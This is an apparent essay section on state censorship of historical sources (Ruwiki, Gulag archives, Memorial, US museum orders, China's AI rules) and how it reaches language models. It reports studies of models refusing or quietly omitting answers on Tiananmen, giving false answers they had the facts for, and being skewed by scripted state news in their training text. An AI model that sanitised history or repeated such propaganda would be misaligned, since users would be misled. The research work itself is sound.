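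Wikipedia poses a different problem for the Russian government, because its owner is abroad and refuses to delete what Russian law forbids. Russian courts were still imposing fines of many millions of roubles for this in November 2026, according to the Russian news site FederalPress in *Штрафы, фейки и блокировки* ("Fines, fakes and blocks") (Ветохин, 2026). In 2023 Valery Fadeev, the head of the president's human rights council, proposed blocking Wikipedia entirely because of "distortions" in its articles on history and politics. The Kremlin answered that Russia first needed its own full equivalent, according to the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az in *В России перестала открываться «Википедия»* ("Wikipedia has stopped opening in Russia").

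The authorities could more easily pressure Wikipedia's supporters inside Russia. Wikimedia RU, the association that supported Russian-language volunteers, announced in December 2023 that it would close. Its director, Stanislav Kozlovsky, had lost his post at Moscow State University after learning that the state planned to name him a "foreign agent".

By then Russia had a domestic candidate to replace Wikipedia. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the same association, had launched Ruwiki in June 2023. It is a fork of Russian Wikipedia, meaning a copy that its new owners develop separately, and Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to make one. Medeyko's project then edited the copied articles to comply with Russian law.

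Pressure on the original has since increased. In November 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it might be declared an "undesirable" organisation, a status that makes any work with it a crime, according to Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026). If that happened, the authorities would block its sites and could treat even volunteering as an offence, including by Russians living abroad, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). The office accused the Foundation of a campaign to destabilise Russia but gave no evidence.

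That accusation did not concern history in particular, but the ban would cut readers off from articles on history along with everything else. Many Russians lost access to Wikipedia for some hours on 28 August, according to The Moscow Times' *Access Restored to Wikipedia in Russia After Overnight Outage* (2026). Ruwiki has not replaced Wikipedia so far. Kolomychenko (2026), in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable”?*, judges that the Kremlin has failed to develop a viable alternative.

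### What Ruwiki's editors changed

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared Ruwiki with Russian Wikipedia article by article, using data from May to September 2023. Both sites run on the same software, and Ruwiki had kept Wikipedia's revision numbers, so the researchers could find the last version of each article that the two sites shared and see what Ruwiki's editors changed afterwards.

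They checked 1,925,452 articles. Over 97 per cent were plain copies, and 17,745 were unavailable on Ruwiki. Ruwiki's editors had altered 33,664, or 1.75 per cent. The editors had changed the text in a little over half of these, and only things such as tags, references or images in the rest.

These few articles attracted 14.2 per cent of page views on Russian Wikipedia, and those with changes to the text attracted 9.6 per cent. If people look up the same subjects on Ruwiki, about one visit in ten leads to altered text. A random sample of 100 articles would contain about one with altered text on average, and 38 per cent of such samples would contain none. A sample of 100 drawn in proportion to readership would contain nearly ten on average. The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects, and Ruwiki's editors had altered 77.5 per cent of the articles connected with both Ukraine and Russia.

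To sort the changes, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, summarise each one in at most 40 words. They grouped similar summaries, then had the model describe each group and reassign the summaries that fitted badly. The shares are approximate because one model did all of this.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 24% | A bay in "Kherson region, Ukraine" is now in "Kherson region of Russia" |
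| Templates and page data | 18% | New geographical classifications |
| Cultural data and age labels | 12% | An 18+ tag on pages about adult films |
| Wording about the war | 11% | No more "invasion" or "war" |
| Notices urging editors to take care | 10% | No notice on the article about the medal "For the Return of Crimea" |
| Sanctions | 8% | A man is under sanctions, but no longer "due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine" |
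| Medicines | 5% | A tag for Russian drug legislation |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% | Rewritten passages on notable figures |
| Other | 10% | Changes that fitted no group |

Territory, wording and sanctions together make up about 44 per cent of the changes, and all three concern the war in Ukraine. The edit about sanctions is an example of sanitisation because it removes the reason governments imposed them. The remaining sentence still lists those governments and is true, so an automated check for false statements would probably pass it.

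The study is less informative about how Ruwiki treats the more distant past. None of the groups covers Stalin, the Soviet famines or the Second World War, so Ruwiki's editors had either changed little on these subjects in their first months or made changes that were classed as "other". The researchers also left out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. They found that 53 per cent of Ruwiki's edits were made in weekday office hours, compared with 40 per cent on Russian Wikipedia. This may mean that Ruwiki pays its editors, though Russian Wikipedia's editors are probably spread over more time zones.

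Ruwiki could influence language models even if few people read it. Its founder has announced plans to train models on its text, and other developers may collect it by accident. Their software for removing duplicates could treat an altered article as a copy of the Wikipedia original and keep either one. People who visit Ruwiki can see which site they are reading, but a model trained on both encyclopedias may repeat Ruwiki's version without indicating the source.

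### What protects an encyclopedia, and what a model lacks

Outside review by people whom the administrators could not block ended the Croatian takeover. A language model's developer also decides how to handle complaints about its own product, so users have similar reasons to want reviewers whom the developer does not control. Ruwiki's editors left more than 97 per cent of the encyclopedia unchanged, and a model with changes as narrow as theirs would do well on a general history test. Reviewers would be more likely to find such changes by testing the model on questions that people often ask and on events that a government has reason to rewrite. They should also publish their reasons, as the Foundation did for Croatian Wikipedia in 2021 but not for its bans on Serbian editors in 2026.

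Having several editions also helped, because the Croatian wording on Jasenovac stood out against that of four others. An edition can be evasive about one crime and frank about another. When researchers compared articles on the killing of Bosnian Muslims by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in 1995, the Croatian and Bosnian versions called it genocide, while an early Serbian version played it down. But the 2021 assessment partly blamed separate editions for the trouble, because each had lost its internal critics. The two findings are compatible if readers need several independent accounts, each written by people who disagree with one another. Readers must also be able to find these accounts. The Serbo-Croatian edition existed throughout the takeover, but one editor called that edition "invisible" to most Croatians, and search engines favoured the national editions.

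A user can compare models from different developers in the same way, allowing for the overlap in their training text. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned its editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation. The ban helps keep the encyclopedia usable for checking models, whereas xAI's Grokipedia is written by a model.

The Serbian edition had rules that protected it after its founders stepped back, while the Croatian edition had few. Companies also change owners and managers. If a developer has published a policy on contested history, including who may change the policy, users can hold the next management to it. But a rule helps only if its content is sound and someone independent can enforce it. The Croatian administrators cited rules to silence their critics, and Ruwiki's editors alter articles to obey the law.

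The most serious flaw in comparing models to encyclopedias is that a model has no public record of edits. Investigators could read Croatian Wikipedia's log even for the height of the takeover, and later editors could use it to restore older text. The study of Ruwiki depended on a similar log. Subscribers to the Soviet encyclopedia were notified of a change by letter. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question every month may notice that "invasion" has become "operation", but cannot see who caused the change or whether anyone intended it.

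Restoring one paragraph also cannot repair a model, because the model generates each answer anew. The developer has to retrain it or add an instruction, and either may alter answers on other subjects. Developers could make such changes easier to trace by publishing dated copies of their system prompts and keeping retired models available to researchers. Researchers could then compare old and new answers, as they did with the two encyclopedias, but if a change came from training, they would still have to infer its cause from the answers alone.

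## Soviet records and US federal sites: archives under state pressure

Anyone who corrects an encyclopedia needs sources outside it. The Soviet state held the best sources on the history of its labour camps and kept them closed until about 1990. The camps' common name, the Gulag, comes from the Russian initials of the office that ran them, which was part of the NKVD, Joseph Stalin's interior ministry and secret police.

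### Estimates before and after the archives opened

Without the camp files, historians relied on censuses, memoirs and the testimony of former prisoners. Their estimates of how many people the secret police shot in 1937 and 1938, the worst years of the terror, ranged from 500,000 to 7 million. Historians on both sides expected the archives to confirm their estimates.

*Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) published figures from the Gulag's own records and compared them with earlier estimates, including those of Robert Conquest, author of *The Great Terror*, a standard work on the purges. Viktor Zemskov had seen some of these records earlier, but the authorities had not let him cite them properly, so other historians could not check his numbers.

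| | Conquest (1990) | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7–8 million | At most about 2.5 million |
| Camp prisoners, 1938 | About 7 million | 1.9 million |
| Camp prisoners, 1952 | 12 million | 2.5 million |
| Deaths in the camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 |
| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 |

Conquest's estimates were closest to the records on executions, at about 1.5 times the recorded number. His estimate of deaths in the camps was twelve times the recorded number. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, says Conquest's figure for executions was more accurate than some academics' figures, but considers personal testimony a poor source of numbers. Most of that testimony also came from political prisoners, who by the official classification outnumbered other inmates only in 1946 and 1947. A model that has learned about the Gulag largely from memoirs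 may therefore describe the typical prisoner as a dissident.

Getty and his co-authors also added up the recorded deaths for most of the Stalin period. They found 1,053,829 in the camps from 1934 to 1953, 86,582 in prisons, 389,521 among peasants in exile settlements, and 786,098 executions for political crimes. The total is just over 2.3 million. They warned against treating this figure as exact, because the records may count some victims twice and leave out others, such as people who died during wartime deportations.

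Sound sources therefore support very different estimates of how many people Stalin killed, because they count different things. The secret police shot about 682,000 people in two years. Recorded executions and deaths in custody total 2.3 million. Ellman estimates about 10 million excess deaths between 1926 and 1939, including those from famine. Prisoner totals also depend on who is counted. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gulag Accounts* gives the economic historian R. W. Davies's total for 1953 as nearly 5.5 million. This is more than twice the 1952 figure in the table because Davies included people in exile settlements. A model's answer should include what its figure counts as well as where it comes from.

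### What the records leave out

Some historians doubted the new figures. Rosefielde, in *Documented Homicides and Excess Deaths*, pointed out that the recorded population of the camps and colonies at the end of 1936 was less than half the number the NKVD gave the census board in 1937. Conquest dismissed the data as fabricated. Stephen Wheatcroft, a leading proponent of lower estimates, conceded in *Victims of the Soviet Secret Police* that the sources were partly incompatible, but denied that this made them useless.

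Later criticism has focused on how the camps counted deaths. From 1930 the camps had procedures for discharging prisoners who were too ill to work, and by 1942 the list of qualifying conditions included two bureaucratic terms for starvation. Discharging dying prisoners saved food and lowered a camp's reported mortality. In April 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade camps to include the deaths of released prisoners in their statistics, so the records list a prisoner who died on the train home as freed.

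Ellman estimated how many deaths in 1937 and 1938 the NKVD's data could have missed. Taken literally, the data give 834,000 deaths: 682,000 people shot in secret police cases, 150,000 deaths in detention, and 2,000 other executions. Allowing for unrecorded killings and deaths in detention raises the total to 1,055,000. The camps also released 644,000 people in those years. If all of them had died by the end of 1938, the total would be about 1.7 million, but many were fit for work, so Ellman assumed that three-quarters survived. The other 161,000 bring the total to about 1.2 million, the upper end of his range, which starts at 950,000.

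For the whole history of the camps, the three main estimates are 1.7, 2.5 and 6 million deaths among roughly 18 million prisoners. The lowest comes from accepting the central records. The highest comes from Golfo Alexopoulos, who in 2017 added an allowance for deaths after release. She based part of her argument on a 1948 report, in which she mistook transfers between camps for mass releases. Nakonechnyi produced the middle estimate in *‘Factory of invalids’* (2020). He calculated that the camps released about a million people on medical grounds between 1930 and 1955, and that 800,000 to 850,000 of them died as a result of their imprisonment. His estimate is provisional because nobody recorded what happened to most of them, but he traced such deaths in local files for several camps.

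Local files also contain deaths that clerks recorded as escapes. In a blog post, Nakonechnyi quotes a June 1933 order for staff in a western Siberian settlement district to list 2,809 missing people as escaped, although searchers had already found the bodies of 1,446 of them. In September the district commandant reported that the number of escapes was wrong. A historian who read only the summary reports in Moscow would have no reason to suspect this. Regional archives were fairly open in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Nakonechnyi writes that they no longer are.

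### Memorial and its databases

Soviet dissidents, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, founded Memorial in the late 1980s to document political repression. Its staff copied official files while they could, and Getty and colleagues used a document that Memorial had photocopied in the interior ministry's archive. Memorial also compiled a list of victims by name. The first edition, a CD issued in 2001, held 130,000 names, and the fourth, issued in 2007, held more than 2.6 million, according to The Barents Observer. Names also help researchers count victims. Gulag.online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* explains that official arrest totals do not equal the number of people arrested, because the police arrested some people four or five times.

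In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the dissolution of Memorial International for repeatedly breaking the country's "foreign agents" law, which requires organisations to label everything they publish. The authorities also accused it of misrepresenting the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive (2022), an American research institute, reported that the Supreme Court rejected Memorial's appeal in the week Russian troops invaded Ukraine, although the European Court of Human Rights had told Russia to delay the dissolution. The European court later ruled that the dissolution had violated freedom of association.

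On 9 April 2026, Russia's Supreme Court declared the "International Public Movement Memorial" extremist. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that the judges excluded Memorial's lawyers from the single closed hearing and that the case file was classified top secret. The court justified the ruling by saying that Memorial's work was "anti-Russian" and eroded historical and moral values. Anyone who takes part in an extremist organisation risks up to 12 years in prison, and Reuters' *Russia brands Nobel-winning rights group Memorial an extremist movement* (2026) reports that people who only share Memorial's material can now be prosecuted too. Memorial (2026) replied that no organisation of that name existed and that the authorities had kept the description vague so that they could prosecute anyone connected with Memorial.

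The state has also acted against museums and official commemoration. Moscow's Gulag History Museum closed in 2024 and is to become a museum about Nazi crimes. A co-founder of Memorial told DW that the government's policy on commemorating victims no longer mentions mass repression (*Russian Memorial human rights NGO labeled 'extremist'*, 2026). In June 2026 a state agency added the museum at Perm-36, a former labour camp, to its list of terrorist and extremist organisations, according to *Moscow adds human rights organisations to 'terrorist list'* (Staalesen, 2026).

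Memorial had prepared its databases for some of this pressure. In January 2024 it and its partners opened Memsearch, a search engine that covers dozens of databases and websites, including the list of victims, which by then held more than three million records. The Czech organisation Gulag.cz built it and described the project in *Memory of Repression* (2024). Memorial's paper archive is more exposed, because the authorities could now claim it as the property of an extremist organisation. In 2023 they arrested the head of a history centre in Perm on suspicion of smuggling documents to Germany.

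Memorial continues its work abroad, but it has advised supporters in Russia to take down its logos and links. This affects language models even if Memorial's databases survive. As people in Russia stop quoting Memorial and linking to it, its findings will become rarer in new Russian-language training text and harder to retrieve, since search engines use links to find and rank pages. A company that runs a chatbot in Russia also has a legal reason to exclude Memorial's pages, much as Ruwiki's editors change articles to comply with the law.

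### The United States since 2025

On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". In it he blamed a "concerted and widespread effort to rewrite our Nation's history" for replacing facts with ideology, as quoted in Liberties' *Untruth and Insanity in American History*. The order singled out the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the main national museums, and the National Park Service. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores Truth and Sanity to American History* (2025) describes the aim as a Smithsonian that celebrates the country's history and "makes America proud". He directed the vice president, who sits on the Smithsonian's board, to work to remove "improper, divisive, or anti-American ideology".

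The American Historical Association said that the order misrepresented the Smithsonian's work and that a nation's history includes tragedies as well as achievements. That July the National Museum of American History took down a label that mentioned Trump's two impeachments, and in August it put up a reworded one. The Smithsonian denied that the administration had asked it to remove the label.

The main court case concerns the President's House in Philadelphia, the site of the home where George Washington lived as president. In January 2026 the Park Service removed panels there about nine people Washington had enslaved. The city sued, and in February a district judge ordered the panels' return. On 18 June a federal appeals court ruled that the administration could replace the exhibit, according to ABC News' *Trump administration can replace slavery exhibit at President's House in Philadelphia*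 (2026). 6abc's *Reaction after appeals court ruling allows changes to President's House exhibits* (2026) reported that city officials and campaigners called the decision a major setback.

In late July the Federal Register (2026) published another order on the Smithsonian, after a months-long review by the president's Domestic Policy Council. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores Trust in the Smithsonian Institution* (2026) links the new order to the 2025 one and to the aim of "reversing the spread of divisive ideology".

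The administration is right that exhibits interpret the past. Values influence what a curator emphasises, as they influenced historians' verdicts on Reconstruction. It is a fact, however, that nine enslaved people lived in Washington's household in Philadelphia. A revised exhibit could place them in a different story without misleading anyone, but leaving them out would be sanitisation.

### Taking down a panel and taking away a record

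The Philadelphia panels were a display based on evidence kept elsewhere. In 1796, for example, the household advertised in a newspaper for the return of Ona Judge, one of the nine, who had escaped. Historians can still read and write about that notice, and the city can print the panels' text on leaflets. But a Siberian commandant's report may exist in a single copy, and if an archive closes the file, historians lose the only proof that the people listed as escaped had died.

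Russia's measures are also much more severe than the American ones. Russia has dissolved the country's leading independent organisation for this research, tried it in secret and made its publications dangerous to share. The American orders apply to institutions the federal government runs or funds. Opponents have challenged changes in open court, and historians outside government are still free to publish their findings.

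The difference between a display and a record matters less for a language model than for a historian. Few developers train models on handwritten ledgers, but they do collect museum websites, where curators have turned the ledgers into readable text. If a museum removes such a page, a later model may learn less about the subject even though every original document is safe. Federal websites also have a reputation for reliability, so models that give more weight to government sources may readily adopt the revised wording. A separate federal order covers the AI models that agencies buy.

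### Why a model notices a false document sooner than a missing one

A missing document creates no conflict with a model's other evidence, while a false one can, as the forged Dresden order does with the genuine police reports. The Gulag's mortality tables look complete, and every death in them may be real, but they leave out the prisoners who died after their release.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models detect missing text. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and computer code, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrong answers. When the researchers instead inserted lines into the poems that did not belong there, the three models they tested found nearly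 all of them. The researchers suspect that deletions are harder to detect because the models work by relating pieces of the input to one another, and a deleted line leaves no piece to relate to.

Newer models will probably do better on this test. But Fu and colleagues gave the models the original for comparison, which a user asking about the Gulag does not do. Without the original, a model can only judge whether a document ought to exist.

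Suppose that a search of intact archives would find records of a massacre nine times in ten if it happened, and would find nothing if it did not. An empty result then multiplies the odds that the massacre happened by 0.1, so a model that started at even odds should lower its probability to about 9 per cent. If there is also an 80 per cent chance that the state has removed any such records, the chance of an empty result after a real massacre is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82, and the model should lower its probability only to 45 per cent. Retrieval software returns the same empty list in both cases, so the model needs separate information about what the state has closed or deleted.

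### Copies, provenance and lists of removals

Archivists protect records first by copying them, and it matters where they keep the copies. Suppose an archive has three copies in one country, each with a 10 per cent chance of accidental loss over some period, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a ban that destroys them all. The chance of losing everything is about 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it due to the ban. If the copies are in three countries where bans are equally likely but independent, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Memorial's partnership with a Czech organisation follows this logic, though a search engine helps only while the databases behind it remain online somewhere.

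In the United States, the Internet Archive and several libraries have copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term since 2008. In April 2025 journalists compared archived versions of a Park Service page on the Underground Railroad, the network that helped enslaved people escape, and found that Harriet Tubman's portrait was missing. The agency restored it. Such copies also reach language models. If a developer includes older web crawls in the training data, they can preserve pages that a government has deleted, just as they preserve outdated Wikipedia articles.

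A copy is more useful if readers can tell that it is faithful. Archivists therefore keep provenance records of who held a document, when someone copied it and where the original is. For a digital file, they add a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. Getty and colleagues gave a file and page number for almost every figure so that critics could look for errors. Pretraining usually separates a text from this information. A retrieval system can keep the two together and show users, for example, that a document is a photocopy Memorial made in a ministry archive. This also helps guard against forgeries presented as rescued records.

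Public lists of removals address the problem of missing records most directly. A museum that withdraws a web page can leave a notice at the same address with the date, the reason and a link to an archived copy. Search software can find the notice, and a model can learn from it but not from a missing page. In *AbsenceBench*, marking each gap improved the tested models' scores by 35.7 per cent on average. But whoever controls a website can delete the notice along with the page, so an outside library needs to keep the list too.

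## China: state control of models and of the text they learn from

China's government regulates language models directly, whereas Russia's affects them only indirectly, by closing archives and prosecuting people who share copies. China's rules apply only to companies that offer chatbots to the public in China, which must keep certain content out of the answers. But the Chinese government also scripts a great deal of news, which can affect American models too, because developers in any country may collect it as training text.

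### What the rules require

Internet companies do most of the censoring in China. They must monitor their own platforms, and the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine or close those that fail to do so. The government extended this system to language models with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, set out the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Developers must use lawful training data and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security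 assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets refusal targets for models. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. The questions it should answer must include some on Chinese history and on heroes and martyrs, so a developer can't meet the targets by refusing everything about the past, and needs answers that the regulator will accept.

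The regulator also inspects services after launch. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### What officials mean by "historical nihilism"

Chinese officials call an account of the past "historical nihilism" if it undermines the Communist Party's version of its own history. Document No. 9, a confidential party circular of April 2013, listed historical nihilism among seven dangerous trends. Its examples included disparaging revolutionary heroes and rejecting accepted conclusions about historical events and people. The reason given in the circular was that anyone who rejects the Party's history also denies its right to keep governing. In January 2013, Xi Jinping had argued that the Soviet Union fell partly because people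 there had repudiated Lenin, Stalin and the history of the Soviet party.

Party writers also object that nihilists pick out isolated facts and ignore the wider picture. Historians would agree that this is bad practice, and it was a large part of the case against David Irving. In that case, in London, Mr Justice Gray compared Irving's claims with the documents, but when a Beijing court applied the same idea in 2016, it was mainly concerned with the effect on the reputation of wartime heroes. In 2013 the writer Hong Zhenkuai had questioned details of a famous story from 1941, in which five soldiers cornered by Japanese troops jumped from a cliff on Langya Mountain. Sons of two of the soldiers sued him, and the court ordered him to apologise. It accepted that he had used no openly insulting language, but held that his attention to minor details led readers to doubt the men's heroism. Since 2021,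 defaming heroes and martyrs has carried a sentence of up to three years in prison.

The term "historical nihilism" covers honest revision as well as denial. A Chinese historian who used sound documents to overturn an accepted account, as Du Bois did for Reconstruction, would still be rejecting accepted conclusions. Article 4 of the Measures does not mention historical nihilism, but its ban on harming the nation's image can cover much of the same writing. Internet rules from 2020 also forbid distorting or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs.

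### How Chinese models answer on 1989

On the night of 3 June 1989 and the following morning, the Chinese army shot protesters and bystanders while clearing weeks-long protests from central Beijing. The army killed civilians, but the number has not been established. The government put the dead at between 200 and 300, including soldiers, while other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand. Most of the victims died in the streets leading to Tiananmen Square, not on the square itself. Official histories refer to a political disturbance that the Party ended, and censors remove most other mentions.

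Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. Two of the questions were about the events of 4 June and "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks the next day. The table gives results for all 145 questions, asked in Chinese.

| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8–9% |
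| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8–9% |
| Non-Chinese models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, the group of questions that includes 1989, and the other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. All four rarely refused questions about older events such as the Cultural Revolution or the famine that began in 1959. The Party has its own account of those events, which a model can repeat. The Chinese version of the famine question, listed in Pan and Xu's supplement, even used the official name, "three years of difficulty". The models may therefore have answered questions about the famine without being frank about how many people died.

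A refusal shows users that something is missing, but an omission may not. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives one extreme example of sanitisation, an answer headed "1989 Tiananmen Square Highlights" that lists New Year lanterns, dancers and 50 types of dumpling and never mentions the protests or the army. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in six languages and looked for both behaviours. They found refusals and selective omissions in models from China, Russia and the West, mostly on subjects sensitive to the developer's home audience. A model typically did one or the other, rarely both.

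Answer length is a rough indicator of omission. Pan and Xu found that, excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on the 30 least sensitive questions and about 400 on the full set, roughly a third shorter. GPT-4o's answers were about an eighth shorter on the full set. Length alone is a poor guide, however, because a short answer can be complete, and GPT-4's answers to the full set were shorter than ChatGLM's.

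Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Liu actually took part in the 1989 protests and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in a Chinese prison. The "completely inaccurate" column also includes any answer that failed to convey the key facts, such as a reply about internet censorship that mentioned only lawful management of the internet. The GPT models' rates of 6 to 10 per cent suggest that part of each figure is ordinary error.

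The same model may answer a question truthfully one time and falsely the next. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* selected questions that the Chinese model Qwen3-32B answered inconsistently in this way, on topics including Tiananmen in 1989 and the Great Leap Forward. If a model sometimes answers correctly, its training text must have contained the facts, so ignorance cannot explain the false answers. Because answers vary, a single trial is weak evidence. This includes the trial in Radio Free Asia's opinion article *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025), in which a survivor of the massacre and a younger scholar found that answers from ChatGPT and Grok 3 matched what they knew of the events.

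Refusals appear to be the main difference between Chinese and Western products on current affairs too. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 per cent of the time, mainly because they declined to respond. Ten Western chatbots failed 24 per cent of the time. Because the 53 per cent includes refusals, it is not the rate at which Chinese chatbots repeat propaganda.

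### Do the rules cause the refusals?

Chinese models might refuse more often than foreign ones because of their training text, their developers' general caution, weak technology, or legal requirements. Pan and Xu found that the gap in refusal rates was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against general caution and weak technology. All the models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, as they would if training text mattered. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models, so training text cannot explain most of the gap.

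ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect. That fits the legal explanation, but ChatGLM is only one model, and the university group it came from may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese models refused political requests about China substantially more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional country. General caution would not produce this difference. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The requests were about political activity, not history, but the second result may help explain why models treat the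 mass protests of 1989 differently from the famine. The models changed the subject instead of refusing openly more often in Chinese than in English, which makes the restriction harder to notice in Chinese.

American models also sometimes apply foreign governments' restrictions. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries that restrict political speech, including China, and 14 per cent about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board ran its tests from Australia, outside Chinese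 jurisdiction, and no Chinese regulator supervises these American models, so their refusals must come from their developers' choices or from what the models learned in training.

### Scripted news in the training text

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends articles to newspapers to print, and many papers carry the same text, often without saying where it came from. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies of how such text affects models. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

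In the first study, they searched for this writing in CulturaX, a public training collection made from web crawls, which contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. They split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

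A script and a web page counted as a match if they scored 0.2 or above. A script with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share at least 120, because √(400 × 900) is 600 and 0.2 times 600 is 120. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 per cent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text, matched the scripted text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Most matching pages contained only passages of the scripted text, and only 12 per cent came from a known government or news site. A developer who excluded every such site would still collect about 2.7 million of the matching documents and would train the model on every copy.

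The paper's most quoted comparison is that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio somewhat understates the amount of Wikipedia text, because Waight and colleagues looked for scripted text on any website but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own pages, even though other sites copy it too. When they searched for both by matching text, the ratio was 12 to 1, which is still a large imbalance and is the fairer figure to cite.

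CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what they train on. The second study therefore tested whether commercial models had been trained on the scripted text. It gave them the first ten words of 1,000 20-word phrases typical of that text and asked for the rest. A completion counted as memorised if it needed few enough character changes to match the original. Five GPT and Claude models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a share at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training text, but not that they changed what the models say about China.

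### What training on the scripts does to a model

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested that directly by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then received the same English training in how to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the English training, and chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the Chinese text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the copy's answer about 50 per cent of the time.

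After only 6,400 scripted articles, the trained model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The original model answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?" After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy and cited "people's democracy", the Party's term. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

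Because the researchers controlled the training text, this experiment can show that scripted news made the model more favourable to the government than similar unscripted news did. It cannot show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripts last, and text seen late in training tends to influence a model more. In ordinary pretraining, the scripts would be scattered among billions of other pages. A repeat with Llama 3.1 suggests that the result does not depend on the choice of model, but it does not test whether the order of the text matters.

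### The same question in two languages

If scripted news influences commercial models, they should favour the Chinese government more when people ask in Chinese. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language the question had been in. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

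The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models. For China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 69 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, but those about Britain and the United States did not. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

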